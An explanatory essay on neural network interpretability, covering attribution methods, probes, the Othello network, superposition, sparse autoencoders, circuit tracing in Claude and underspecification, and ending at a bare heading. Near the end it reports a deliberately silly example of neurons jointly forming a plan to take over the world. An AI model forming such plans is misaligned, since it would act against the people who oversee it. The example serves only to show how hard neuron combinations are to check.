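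Integrated gradients average each input's gradient along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where both inputs equal α and the output is min(1, 2α). Each gradient is 1 until α reaches ½ and 0 after that, so each input scores 0.5. Shapley values average each input's contribution over the two orders in which the inputs can be changed from 0 to 1. In either order, the first input raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Each input comes first in one of the two orders, so each again scores 0.5.

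An occlusion score of 0 correctly indicates that changing that input alone would not change the output, but it is a poor guide to where the output came from. Models often have several clues that are each enough to produce the output, such as a horse and a source tag in the same picture, so covering one clue at a time can give all of them a score of 0.

### Completeness and what it leaves open

Integrated gradients and Shapley values both satisfy a condition called completeness. The scores add up to the output minus the output at the reference input:

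*a*₁ + … + *aₙ* = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)

For Shapley values, this holds because the changes in any one order add up to the full change from *f*(*x*′) to *f*(*x*). For integrated gradients, it holds because the sum of the gradients, each multiplied by the distance its input moves, is the rate at which the output changes along the line, and adding up that rate over the whole line gives the total change.

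Sundararajan and colleagues think completeness matters most when people use the output as a number, as in a model that sets insurance premiums. An applicant charged £200 more than the reference customer could see the whole £200 divided among age, address and other inputs. But completeness doesn't determine how to divide it, so a method that always assigned the whole £200 to address would also be complete.

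Even sensible complete methods can disagree. For example, integrated gradients and Shapley values differ for *f* = *x*₁ × *x*₂², with the same actual and reference inputs as before. The output again rises from 0 to 1. On the straight line, where both inputs equal α, the gradient is α² for *x*₁ and 2α² for *x*₂. The averages, and hence the integrated gradients, are 1/3 and 2/3. For the Shapley values, the inputs change one at a time. The first change has no effect because the other input is still 0, and the second raises the output to 1. Each input changes second in one of the two orders, so each scores 1/2.

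| Method | Scores for min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂) | Scores for *x*₁ × *x*₂² | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 and 0 | 1 and 2 | no |
| Occlusion | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | no |
| Integrated gradients | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/3 and 2/3 | yes |
| Shapley values | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | yes |

The two methods disagree because they evaluate the model at different inputs. This kind of Shapley value uses only the four combinations of 0s and 1s, where *x*₁ × *x*₂² equals *x*₁ × *x*₂. Integrated gradients also use the values in between, where the square makes a difference. If the inputs are yes-or-no facts about a loan applicant, the values in between don't exist, so the Shapley scores seem more sensible. If the inputs are two drug doses, there is a good case for taking the square into account.

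Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a starker example, min(*x*₁, *x*₂) with an actual input of (1, 3) and a reference input of (0, 0). Integrated gradients assign the whole output to *x*₁ because it is the smaller input along the straight line from the reference to the actual input, while Shapley values split the output equally. They admit that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" argues for its method, integrated gradients, by listing conditions that any good attribution method should satisfy. One is that two networks with the same output for every input should get the same scores. Integrated gradients satisfy this condition, so they would give the same scores to Models B and C from the circles-and-squares example. Layer-wise relevance propagation can violate it, because its scores depend on how the network arranges the calculation.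 The horse study used layer-wise relevance propagation, but it is still convincing because its main evidence is that removing or adding the tag changed the prediction.

They also argued that integrated gradients are the only method of their type that satisfies a certain set of conditions. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. The paper proves four new results, each giving a different set of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfy within a class of methods. Shapley values also have a uniqueness theorem, but Sundararajan and Najmi point out that it applies only after someone decides what output to assign when inputs are missing. Researchers decide this in different ways and get very different scores.

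Relevance scores also depend on the choice of reference input. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with *f* = *x*₁ × *x*₂ at (1, 1). Integrated gradients give each input 1/2 when the reference input is (0, 0), but they give 0 to *x*₁ and 1 to *x*₂ when it is (1, 0), because only *x*₂ differs from the reference. For the same reason, a black reference picture gives black pixels a score of 0 however the model uses them. If a model reads black lettering on a white label, all the relevance goes to the white pixels.

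These differences are common in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions and that researchers should report theirs. That is good advice, but readers still have to decide what to believe when the methods disagree. A large, localised finding that an intervention confirms, such as the source tag, can hold up under a different method, while a claim that income mattered slightly more than age for one loan applicant may not.

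### Binding rules with a known answer

In the horse study, a person could recognise the bad rule at a glance. Chemists who train models to screen possible drugs, by predicting which small molecules will bind to a protein, often can't do that because they don't know the true rule. A relevance map that highlights certain atoms could therefore reflect a discovery or a mistake.

In *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem by inventing 16 rules based on ten common groups of atoms and applying them to real molecules from a chemical database. Under one rule, a molecule "binds" if it contains both a fluoride and a carbonyl group. They balanced the data, with 1,200 molecules for every combination of groups present and absent, and kept about a tenth for testing.

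They trained two kinds of neural network on each rule and measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen binder a higher score than a randomly chosen non-binder. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The first kind scored at least 0.992 on held-out molecules for every rule, and the second scored at least 0.98 for all but one rule.

McCloskey and colleagues then used integrated gradients to give each atom a relevance score, and computed a second AUC to measure how well the scores ranked the atoms in the rule above the others. For rules with a single group, this attribution AUC was between 0.97 and 1. For the fluoride-and-carbonyl rule, it was only 0.77 for one network and 0.61 for the other, although both had a perfect AUC on held-out molecules. For a rule requiring three groups (a primary amine, an ether and a phenyl), it was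 0.70 and 0.60.

A low attribution AUC could mean that the network learned the wrong rule, or that it learned the right one and integrated gradients misrepresented it. To find out which, the researchers altered molecules at the atoms where the relevance was misplaced. The network gave one molecule that satisfied the three-group rule a 97% probability of binding, but several irrelevant ring atoms had high scores. When the researchers changed those atoms and inserted a carbon between them and the amine, the predicted probability fell to 20%, even though the new molecule still satisfied the rule. In another case, changing one irrelevant double bond to a single bond reduced the probability from 97% to 1.8%. They found at least one such failure for every rule whose attribution AUC was not high.

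So the networks had learned something other than the intended rules, even with noiseless labels and carefully balanced data. Other fragments in the database were correlated with the rule and served as shortcuts. *Attribution Methods Reveal Flaws in Fingerprint-Based Virtual Screening* (2020) found the same pattern in simpler models, including logistic regression and random forests. These also had very high AUCs but poor attribution scores, and knowing which atoms had misplaced scores again helped the researchers construct molecules that the models misclassified.

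McCloskey and colleagues propose using this procedure to test a hypothesis about a real protein. A chemist writes down the suspected rule, relabels the real molecules to obey it, trains a network on them, and checks whether the network assigns relevance to the atoms in the rule. If it doesn't, the collection of molecules probably contains coincidences that would also mislead a model trained on the real labels. For the protein ADRB2, they tested a rule requiring a benzene ring and a short carbon chain ending in a charged nitrogen group. The network's AUC on held-out molecules was 1.0, but its attribution AUC was 0.11. Random scores would get about 0.5, so the atoms in the rule usually ranked below the others. Only the nitrogen group consistently received high relevance. When the researchers altered a binder so that it broke the rule, the network's prediction fell only from 0.999 to 0.995.

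The altered molecules are strong evidence that the networks learned the wrong rules, because they are counterexamples even if integrated gradients is unreliable. They are weaker evidence for the relevance scores. The researchers chose the alterations by hand and did not compare them with alterations chosen without the scores, so it's unclear how much the scores helped. They say they assumed integrated gradients was faithful, though they regard the successful alterations as confirmation. More systematic checks delete the highest-scoring inputs or randomise the model's weights.

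The study also needed a neutral reference molecule. It used one with all atom properties set to zero, but a network trained in the ordinary way didn't give a neutral prediction for it. McCloskey and colleagues therefore added this molecule to the training data, labelled as a binder half the time and as a non-binder the other half, until the networks gave it a probability of 0.5. Copies of it made up two thirds of every training batch. This was harmless in an experiment on invented rules, but an auditor can't retrain somebody else's finished model to suit the explanation method.

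### What changes for language models

A language model's inputs are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, so a gradient method produces a score for every number, and the researcher has to add up these scores to get one for the token. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a list of zeros as the reference input for text. But the points between a token's numbers and zero don't correspond to any token, and the model may never have processed anything like them.

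The output is harder to deal with. An image classifier has one score for "horse", but a language model may write 500 words, and the formulas need a single number *f*(*x*). One option is to keep the response fixed and use the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it. For a prompt *x* and a response with tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, this is

log *p*(*y* | *x*) = log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) + log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + …

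A researcher can explain a single sentence of the response by adding up the terms for its tokens, but each term also depends on the response so far. A model might copy a patient's age from the prompt into its first sentence and base a recommended dose on it in its third. Deleting the age from the prompt may then hardly change the probability of the third sentence, because the model can still read the age in its first. The prompt would get a low relevance score for the dose even though the age came from the prompt.

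Many of the most capable models are available only through a company's programming interface, which may return just text. Users then can't compute gradients, which require the weights, or apply the formula above, which requires the probabilities. They can still delete part of the prompt and compare the new response with the original. But responses may differ even when the prompt stays the same, so users need to sample several responses for each deletion and have some measure of how similar two texts are. Asking the model to explain its answer is much easier, but the explanation can be plausible and still have little to do with how the model reached that answer.

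Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, designed a method for this setting that scores whole sentences, because a single token often means little on its own. Scoring sentences also reduces the number of inputs and makes a prompt more likely to stay readable when a part is missing. But a sentence's score can't show that the output depended entirely on one word in it, such as "not".

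The method first collects prompts and responses from the model under study and trains a second network, the surrogate, to detect whether a prompt and a response belong together. The surrogate assigns each pair a number called its energy, E, which should be low for genuine pairs. During training it compares genuine pairs with false ones. Some false pairs contain a response by a person or another language model, which teaches the surrogate to recognise the style of the model under study. Others combine part of a prompt with part of a response to a different prompt, so that the surrogate learns which sentences go together.

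A third network, the interpreter, then learns to choose the prompt sentences that matter for a selected part of the response. For each prompt sentence it produces a weight *m* between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the interpreter to minimise

E(chosen sentences, selected response) − E(remaining sentences, selected response) + λ × (sum of the weights)

The first term rewards choosing sentences that fit the response, and the second penalises leaving such sentences out. The third, weighted by λ, discourages choosing every sentence. After training, the interpreter can explain a response in a single run without querying the language model again. An exact Shapley calculation for a prompt of 20 sentences would need over a million queries for each response.

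Rezaee and colleagues tested the method on three language models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they treated as black boxes although its weights are public. They report that the interpreter is competitive with other attribution methods. But its scores describe the surrogate directly and the language model only indirectly, and they state that the method is observational, not causal. If a prompt gives a meeting time in two sentences and the response repeats it, both sentences could get high weights because they fit the response, although deleting either one might change nothing. An instruction such as "answer as a lawyer would" could get a low weight if it doesn't resemble any line of the response, even though it may affect every line.

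The training procedure includes an optional step that is closer to an intervention. At regular intervals, it prompts the language model with only the chosen sentences and uses the new response to update the surrogate. Rezaee and colleagues found that they could omit this step on standard benchmarks. Omitting it saves queries, but the scores are then based on less evidence of the language model's actual behaviour.

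## The case for reading the model's internal states

Rezaee and colleagues trained a stand-in for the language model because they treated the model as a black box. A researcher who has the weights can record every number the model computes between prompt and response, and can change any of them to see how the response changes.

People who study a model's internal states think that what it has learned is the information it has built up about its inputs and the computation it runs on that information. Outputs and relevance scores describe only the results for the inputs somebody tried. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out that a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the moves so far in a table. It would be perfectly accurate, but they see no use in saying that it has a model of the game.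 In a game too large for a complete table, such a program would fail at the first sequence of moves missing from its table, while one that kept track of the board could continue.

*Curve Detectors*, a 2020 study of image networks, states the most ambitious version of the view. If every neuron were meaningful and the connections between neurons formed meaningful circuits, researchers could hope to reverse engineer a whole network. A circuit is a group of connected parts that carries out a recognisable step, such as detecting a car from its wheels and windows.

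On the O'Reilly podcast *Generative AI in the Real World*, Anthropic researcher Emmanuel Ameisen compares studying a model's internal states to biology. His team looks for parts of a model that become active in a given situation, then turns one off to see whether the model stops doing what they think that part does. They have a large advantage over biologists because they can measure every neuron exactly and rerun the same input as often as they like.

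### Training and scoring a probe

To train a probe for a property, such as whether a product review is favourable, a researcher runs the model on labelled reviews and saves the activation *z* that one layer produces for each. The model's own weights stay fixed. The usual probe is

*p* = σ(*w*·*z* + *b*)

This is the logistic regression that Breiman ran on his hepatitis patients, with activations in place of medical records. *w*·*z* is the weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, σ turns it into the probability *p* that the review is favourable, and training adjusts *w* and *b* to fit the labels.

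Like the image networks trained on random labels, a probe can fit its training examples without finding anything the network has learned. If a layer produces 4,096 numbers and the researcher has 1,000 examples, some choice of *w* will almost always fit them. Researchers therefore score the probe on held-out examples and compare that score with the scores from always guessing the most common label and from using the same probe on an untrained copy of the network. Some also add a control task, in which they train the probe on arbitrary labels to see how much it can memorise.

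Researchers keep probes simple because a large enough probe could compute the property it is testing for from any activation that preserves the input, so its success would reveal little about the model. The simplest probe reads a single neuron. Li and colleagues discuss a 2017 network that learned to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons predicted the reviewer's sentiment as well as the best systems of the time, although the network was not trained to predict sentiment.

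### The Othello network

A well-known use of probes involves Othello, a board game for two players with black and white discs. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A move can therefore change the colour of discs placed much earlier, so a list of moves doesn't directly show each disc's current colour.

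*Emergent World Representations* (Kenneth Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a network trained on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, and the network's only task was to predict the next one. It received no board, colours or rules. Its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another network without the games that began with one particular opening, which make up about a quarter of all possible games. That network's error rate was still only 0.02%.

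They then trained probes to predict whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which use only a weighted sum, got over 20% of the squares wrong, not much better than they did on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%. The activations evidently encoded the board, but apparently in a nonlinear form.

In 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found a simpler form of the network's board representation, which they described in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, and the rules are the same for both with the colours swapped. It therefore codes each disc as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move. Linear probes trained on these labels classified over 99% of the squares correctly in the later layers.

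The first linear probes failed because they were trained to label discs as black or white, which suits people looking at a board but not the network's task. Let *t* be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is, and let *c* be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. A disc belongs to the player about to move if *m* = *t* × *c* is +1. Suppose the activations contain *m* and *t*. The colour is then *c* = *t* × *m*, and no weighted sum of *t* and *m* can reproduce that product in all four cases, though a probe with a hidden layer can compute it.

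To find out whether the network used this internal board, the researchers edited it. Changing a disc's owner can change which moves are legal. If a row has one of my discs, then one of yours, then an empty square, I may play on the empty square because that traps your disc. If your disc became mine, I could play there only if the move trapped a disc in another direction. In the 2022 experiments, the researchers changed the activations until the probe read a different owner for one disc, let the network finish its calculation, and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 test cases, the predictions differed from those legal moves by an average of 2.68 moves without the edit and 0.12 with it.

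The edits also worked for boards that no legal game can reach, which would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised games. Editing later became much simpler with the "mine" and "yours" coding, because adding or subtracting the direction found by a linear probe was enough to change a disc's owner.

### What counts as a learned world model

*Emergent World Representations* called the internal board a world model, a phrase researchers use in many senses. Li and colleagues proposed their definition in 2025 partly because they had seen heated arguments in which it was unclear what people disagreed about.

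They begin with a world in some state *w*. An observation function α turns that state into the network's input, and the first part of the network, *f*₁, turns the input into an activation. The activation contains a world model if there is a readout *g* such that

*g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*)

where φ(*w*) is a simplified description of the world. Real networks satisfy the equation only approximately. Both *g* and φ have to come from classes of simple functions chosen in advance. Without that restriction every network would qualify, because anyone could pick an arbitrary *g* and define φ as whatever came out.

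| Symbol | General meaning | In the Othello network |
|---|---|---|
| *w* | state of the world | a game in progress |
| α | observation | writing down the moves so far |
| *f*₁ | first part of the network | the layers before the probe |
| *g* | simple readout | the linear probe |
| φ | simplified description | each square as mine, yours or empty |

A world model counts as learned only if no equally simple function of the input gives the same description. Li and colleagues note that counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear map of many facts, including geography. So if a linear probe finds the positions of cities in a language model, the network may have built that map or merely carried it over from its data.

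In Othello, whether a square is occupied also fails this condition. Discs never leave the board, so a square outside the starting four is occupied exactly when it appears in the list of moves, and a weighted sum over the list can detect that. Ownership is much harder to read from the input because each flip depends on a combination of earlier moves. The evidence that the network learned a world model therefore comes from how well a probe distinguishes "mine" from "yours". Accuracy averaged over all three labels is higher partly because empty squares are easy to identify.

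Li and colleagues also want to exclude world models that follow trivially from the task, such as a model of the board in a network trained to output the board. The Othello network outputs only moves, and different boards can allow the same moves. They count a network as using its world model if its output can be calculated from that model, which the edits tested. They don't require a network to simulate the results of actions, so the Othello network can qualify without planning ahead.

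Othello is a favourable case because its rules are exact, so researchers can compute the true board for any list of moves. For a model trained on ordinary text, researchers have to choose which of the many properties of the world to look for, and they need labels for each chosen property to train a probe.

### Why one neuron can answer to several concepts

One way to avoid relying on the labels would be to work out what activates each neuron. Barez and colleagues describe early successes, including neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and the length of a line. Other neurons were hard to interpret. One in InceptionV1, an image network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated things polysemantic.

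According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across many neurons, and tolerating some overlap between the directions. A direction claimed to stand for one concept is called a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied small networks in which they could fully explain superposition.

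Two neurons can hold three concepts this way. For example, "dog" could be the pattern (1, 0), "tax" (−0.5, 0.87) and "violin" (−0.5, −0.87), which are three arrows at equal angles. A later layer can test for "dog" by multiplying each neuron's activation by the matching number in the dog pattern and adding the results. The sum is 1 for "dog" and −0.5 for either of the others, so replacing negative sums with 0 leaves a response only to "dog". The same test works for the other two concepts with their own patterns.

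The tests become less accurate when concepts appear together. "Dog" and "tax" together produce (0.5, 0.87), and the test for each gives 0.5 instead of 1. If all three concepts appear, they cancel out. But if each concept appears independently in 1% of inputs, only about one in a hundred of the inputs with any of the concepts contains more than one. A network can then represent a third concept with little loss of accuracy. However, the first neuron becomes harder for a researcher to interpret, because it is positive for dogs and negative for both taxes and violins.

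The risk of confusion grows as more concepts share the same neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with five concepts in two neurons, where "dog" and "heart" together may register as "apple". But a layer of 1,000 neurons can hold far more than 1,000 directions that barely interfere with one another, because two randomly chosen directions typically have an overlap of only about 0.03, where 1 means they are identical.

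A neuron with several meanings doesn't prove superposition. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists three other causes. In the simplest, the concept directions are perpendicular but don't line up with the neurons. If two neurons represent only two concepts, "dog" as (0.71, 0.71) and "tax" as (0.71, −0.71), both neurons respond to both concepts, although there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

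### How a sparse autoencoder works

If concepts are directions, and few of them are active at once, it should be possible to recover the directions without labels. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried this on a very small language model in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a dictionary of directions *d*₁, …, *dₘ* and rebuilds each activation from a few of them.

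For an activation *z*, the autoencoder first computes a strength for every entry:

*s* = ReLU(*Wz* + *b*)

*W* and *b* are weights that it learns, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. It then adds up the entries in proportion to their strengths, along with a fixed offset *c*:

*ẑ* = *c* + *s*₁*d*₁ + … + *sₘdₘ*

In the standard version, training adjusts all these weights and directions to minimise

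‖*z* − *ẑ*‖² + λ(*s*₁ + … + *sₘ*)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages using many entries. Each direction has a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

The number λ sets the balance between the two terms, and it also makes the estimated strengths too low. Suppose an activation consists of one entry with a true strength of 1. If the autoencoder gives that entry a strength of *s*, the loss is (1 − *s*)² + λ*s*, which is smallest at *s* = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, the estimated strength is 0.9. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest strengths.

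The dictionary size *m*, usually much larger than the number of neurons, affects which concepts appear. Suppose a model has perpendicular directions for "red" and "circle", and red circles are common. With one entry for each concept, a red circle has two strengths of 1 and a penalty of 2λ. A single "red circle" entry pointing halfway between the two directions rebuilds the same activation with a strength of √2 and a penalty of only about 1.41λ. A larger dictionary has room for such combined entries, and adding them reduces the training loss. If every circle in the data were red, nothing in training would push the autoencoder to separate the two concepts. So the dictionary isn't a reliable inventory of the concepts that the model uses.

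Anthropic later applied the method to a version of Claude and found millions of features, for people, cities, chemical elements and much else. According to Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024), the features near one for the Golden Gate Bridge included Alcatraz Island and the film *Vertigo*, which is set in San Francisco. When researchers raised the strength of the bridge feature, Claude mentioned the bridge even where it was irrelevant. The researchers said they had no estimate of how many features the model has, and that finding them all might take more computing power than training the model did.

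### How a dictionary entry gets its label

Training produces unlabeled directions. To label one, researchers run the model on a large collection of text, record the direction's strength at every token, and collect the passages where it is strongest. A person or another language model then suggests what the passages have in common. If they all mention bridges, the label might be "bridges".

Neuronpedia, a public website, displays thousands of these entries. One comes from a dictionary of about 65,000 directions for a middle layer of Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model. Its page draws on 16,384 passages of 128 tokens, about 2.1 million in total. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, labelled the entry "camouflage, factual, pseudocode examples, fiber bundle". The direction may have no single meaning, or it may have one that the labelling model missed. A single example can't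 show how common such labels are, but this label alone gives little reason to treat the direction as a concept.

A label that fits the passages where an entry is strongest can also be wrong. Those passages may all concern bridges, while the many passages where the entry is weaker concern San Francisco in general. A better test is to give someone the label, ask them to predict the entry's strength on new passages, including some where it is weak, and compare the predictions with the actual strengths. Researchers also need to compare the results with those from random dictionaries to know how much of a good score comes from what the model learned.

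Dictionary entries are not obviously cleaner than neurons. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* that earlier work had suggested they are, but had not quantitatively compared how the two respond to concepts.

### Tracing a computation in Claude

A list of concepts doesn't show how a model computes with them. In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers that connected dictionary entries into the steps of a computation. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. A transcoder can therefore replace the layer's calculation, using a few active entries in place of thousands of neurons.

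The researchers also held fixed the parts of the model that decide which earlier words to draw information from. For a given prompt, an entry's direct contribution to a later entry is then its strength multiplied by a constant. This let the researchers draw a graph with entries as points and the largest contributions as arrows. The graph divides up an output much as relevance propagation does, but with a labelled concept at each step.

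Asked to continue a poem after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote a line ending in "rabbit". The output alone doesn't show whether the model chose the rhyme in advance or only when it reached the last word. The researchers had expected it to choose at the last word, but TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reports that entries for possible rhymes, including "rabbit", were active at the break between the two lines.

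*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, one of the two Anthropic papers, describes edits that tested this reading. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" entry at the line break, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". When they replaced it with "green", the line ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. In both cases, the words leading up to the ending changed to fit it.

The same paper traced how Claude completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. An entry for Texas became active first and contributed to the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas entries with ones for California, the answer became Sacramento. A model that had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin would have given the same original answer, and people hope to find differences like this by examining internal states.

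These examples are good evidence about those particular prompts. The graphs describe the transcoders, which imitate Claude imperfectly, but the edits to the real model make the conclusions convincing. Anthropic also reported that the method satisfactorily explained only about a quarter of the prompts it tried, so the published examples are not typical.

### Cammarata's claim that neurons are already readable

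If most neurons have a single meaning, many of these methods may be unnecessary. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, made that argument on 15 October 2026 in an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had earlier helped establish the opposite view at OpenAI, where he worked on a 2023 project that used GPT-4 to explain the 307,200 neurons of an older language model, GPT-2 XL. The team could interpret only 1.7% of them.

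The main example is a neuron that responds to both cats and cars, which Cammarata now thinks detects V shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also responds to fox faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These responses are better evidence for the V-shape explanation than its fit to the original pictures, because they test its predictions about new ones.

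Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron acquires new meanings during training that are related to its earlier ones. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, quotes him describing another neuron that responded to "pr", to some encoded web addresses and to some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses, he found that they contained "pr" words.

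Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. A pole appears to be one of the two directions, positive or negative, in which a neuron can respond. He calls the audit preliminary and the essay a working hypothesis. A technical companion paper is still to come.

The contrast between 1.7% and 90% is misleading, as thezvi points out. The figures come from different models and measure different things. The 1.7% figure, from 2023, counts neurons for which a short explanation accounted for more than half of the variation in activation. The 90% figure counts neurons with "one main job", a looser standard that allows for offshoots. The fairest comparison available is for GPT-2 XL itself. Cammarata now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons have one main meaning. The sampling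 error is only about four percentage points either way, so almost all the uncertainty comes from Cammarata's judgement.

Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* illustrates that judgement with an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, warships and insulin, and turns out to detect things made in Italy. But a determined reader can find something in common between most lists of nouns. The explanation would be convincing if the neuron ignored German sports cars and responded to Italian goods that weren't among the examples that suggested it.

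Neel Nanda, who now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, has a similar objection. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that he finds the work interesting but thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. *NeuronScope* (2026) shows that how many meanings a neuron seems to have depends heavily on how they are counted. It uses language models to group a neuron's responses into clusters, and might split one neuron into "contextual causation" and "prepositional usage". Cammarata could count the same neuron as having one function with an offshoot.

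Other research supports reading neurons directly. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the entries of sparse autoencoders do. This makes neurons a reasonable unit for tracing, though it doesn't show that each one has a single meaning. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that many transcoder entries are effectively individual neurons, but it also reports an exception. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in one layer become active, each with several meanings, while transcoder entries that combine two to four neurons pick out "red" much more cleanly.

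The essay also tests what a group of neurons does. Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". Removing 18 "Lion King" neurons changes the answer to "Simba" and leaves "Scar" with a probability of 0.24, compared with 0.91 when 18 random neurons from the same layers are removed instead. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, accepts this as a genuine causal experiment but asks whether all 18 neurons are needed and whether others would do as well.

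He used three smaller models and did not test Goodfire's neurons. He chose groups of 12 neurons that could change the answers to similar two-step questions, and tried every subset of each group. For the *Lion King* question, between four and eight neurons were enough to change the answer, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the model's preferred answer, two non-overlapping subsets could each change it alone. So a successful edit shows that a group of neurons can affect an answer, but not that the model keeps the relevant information only in that group.

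Nanda's deeper worry is that even a correct description of a neuron may leave out what it does in combination with others. Hindustan Times gives the deliberately silly example of a neuron for pointed objects that becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. GPT-2 XL alone has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, so nobody can check such combinations one at a time.

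## Can equally accurate models have learned different things?

In the circles-and-squares example, three models scored 100% on held-out pictures although they didn't all use the same rule. Someone who judges models by their predictions could still doubt that this matters. Training real networks on real data may nearly always lead to much the same rule, or every difference worth knowing about may show up in some prediction.

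Few researchers dispute that equally accurate models can have learned different things. Breiman noted in 2001 that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which several witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

### Fifty copies of one network

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) examines how this affects models that people use. In the paper, a training procedure is underspecified if it could produce many models that do about equally well on held-out data. The user gets one of them arbitrarily, which becomes a problem if they behave differently under distribution shift.

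One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic. Infected people pass on the disease at a rate β per day and stay infectious for D days on average. Early on, almost everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D. Early case counts reveal this difference but not β or D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. The share of people infected at the peak is

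1 − (1 + ln(βD))/(βD)

which is about 30% in the first case and 4.5% in the second. Two forecasters could fit the early data equally well and give a hospital very different advice. In the simulation by D'Amour and colleagues, the forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting procedure happened to start.

Neural networks have a similar arbitrary starting point, the random seed, which is a number that fixes the random choices made in training, such as the initial weights. The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, changing only the seed. Their held-out accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the scores followed a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 copies would typically be about 11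 points apart. Held-out accuracy gave little indication of which copies would do better on the pixelated pictures.

Underspecification explains only the spread between the copies, not why their average fell so far, since all of them did badly on pixelated pictures. The spread depended on the kind of shift. It was 0.3 points when the researchers changed the pictures' brightness, and 0.2 points on a separate collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings.

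Even on the ordinary held-out pictures, two copies gave different answers 16% of the time on average, despite having almost the same accuracy.

Other models varied in ways that matter more to their users. The researchers made 100 versions of the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences are, again changing only the random seeds. The versions' judgements correlated with people's at 0.87 to 0.90. But when the sentences mentioned professions, some versions relied much more than others on gender stereotypes. The correlation between a version's gender associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

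They also trained ten copies of a network that screens retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. Two copies had almost identical calibration on the four types of camera in the training data, but differed clearly on a fifth. A clinic using the fifth type couldn't have chosen between them with the ordinary test set.

This is strong evidence against relying on a single held-out score. It is much weaker evidence against judging models by their predictions, because the researchers found all these differences by testing predictions on more kinds of input, without needing to examine the networks' activations.

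### A network that predicts orbits

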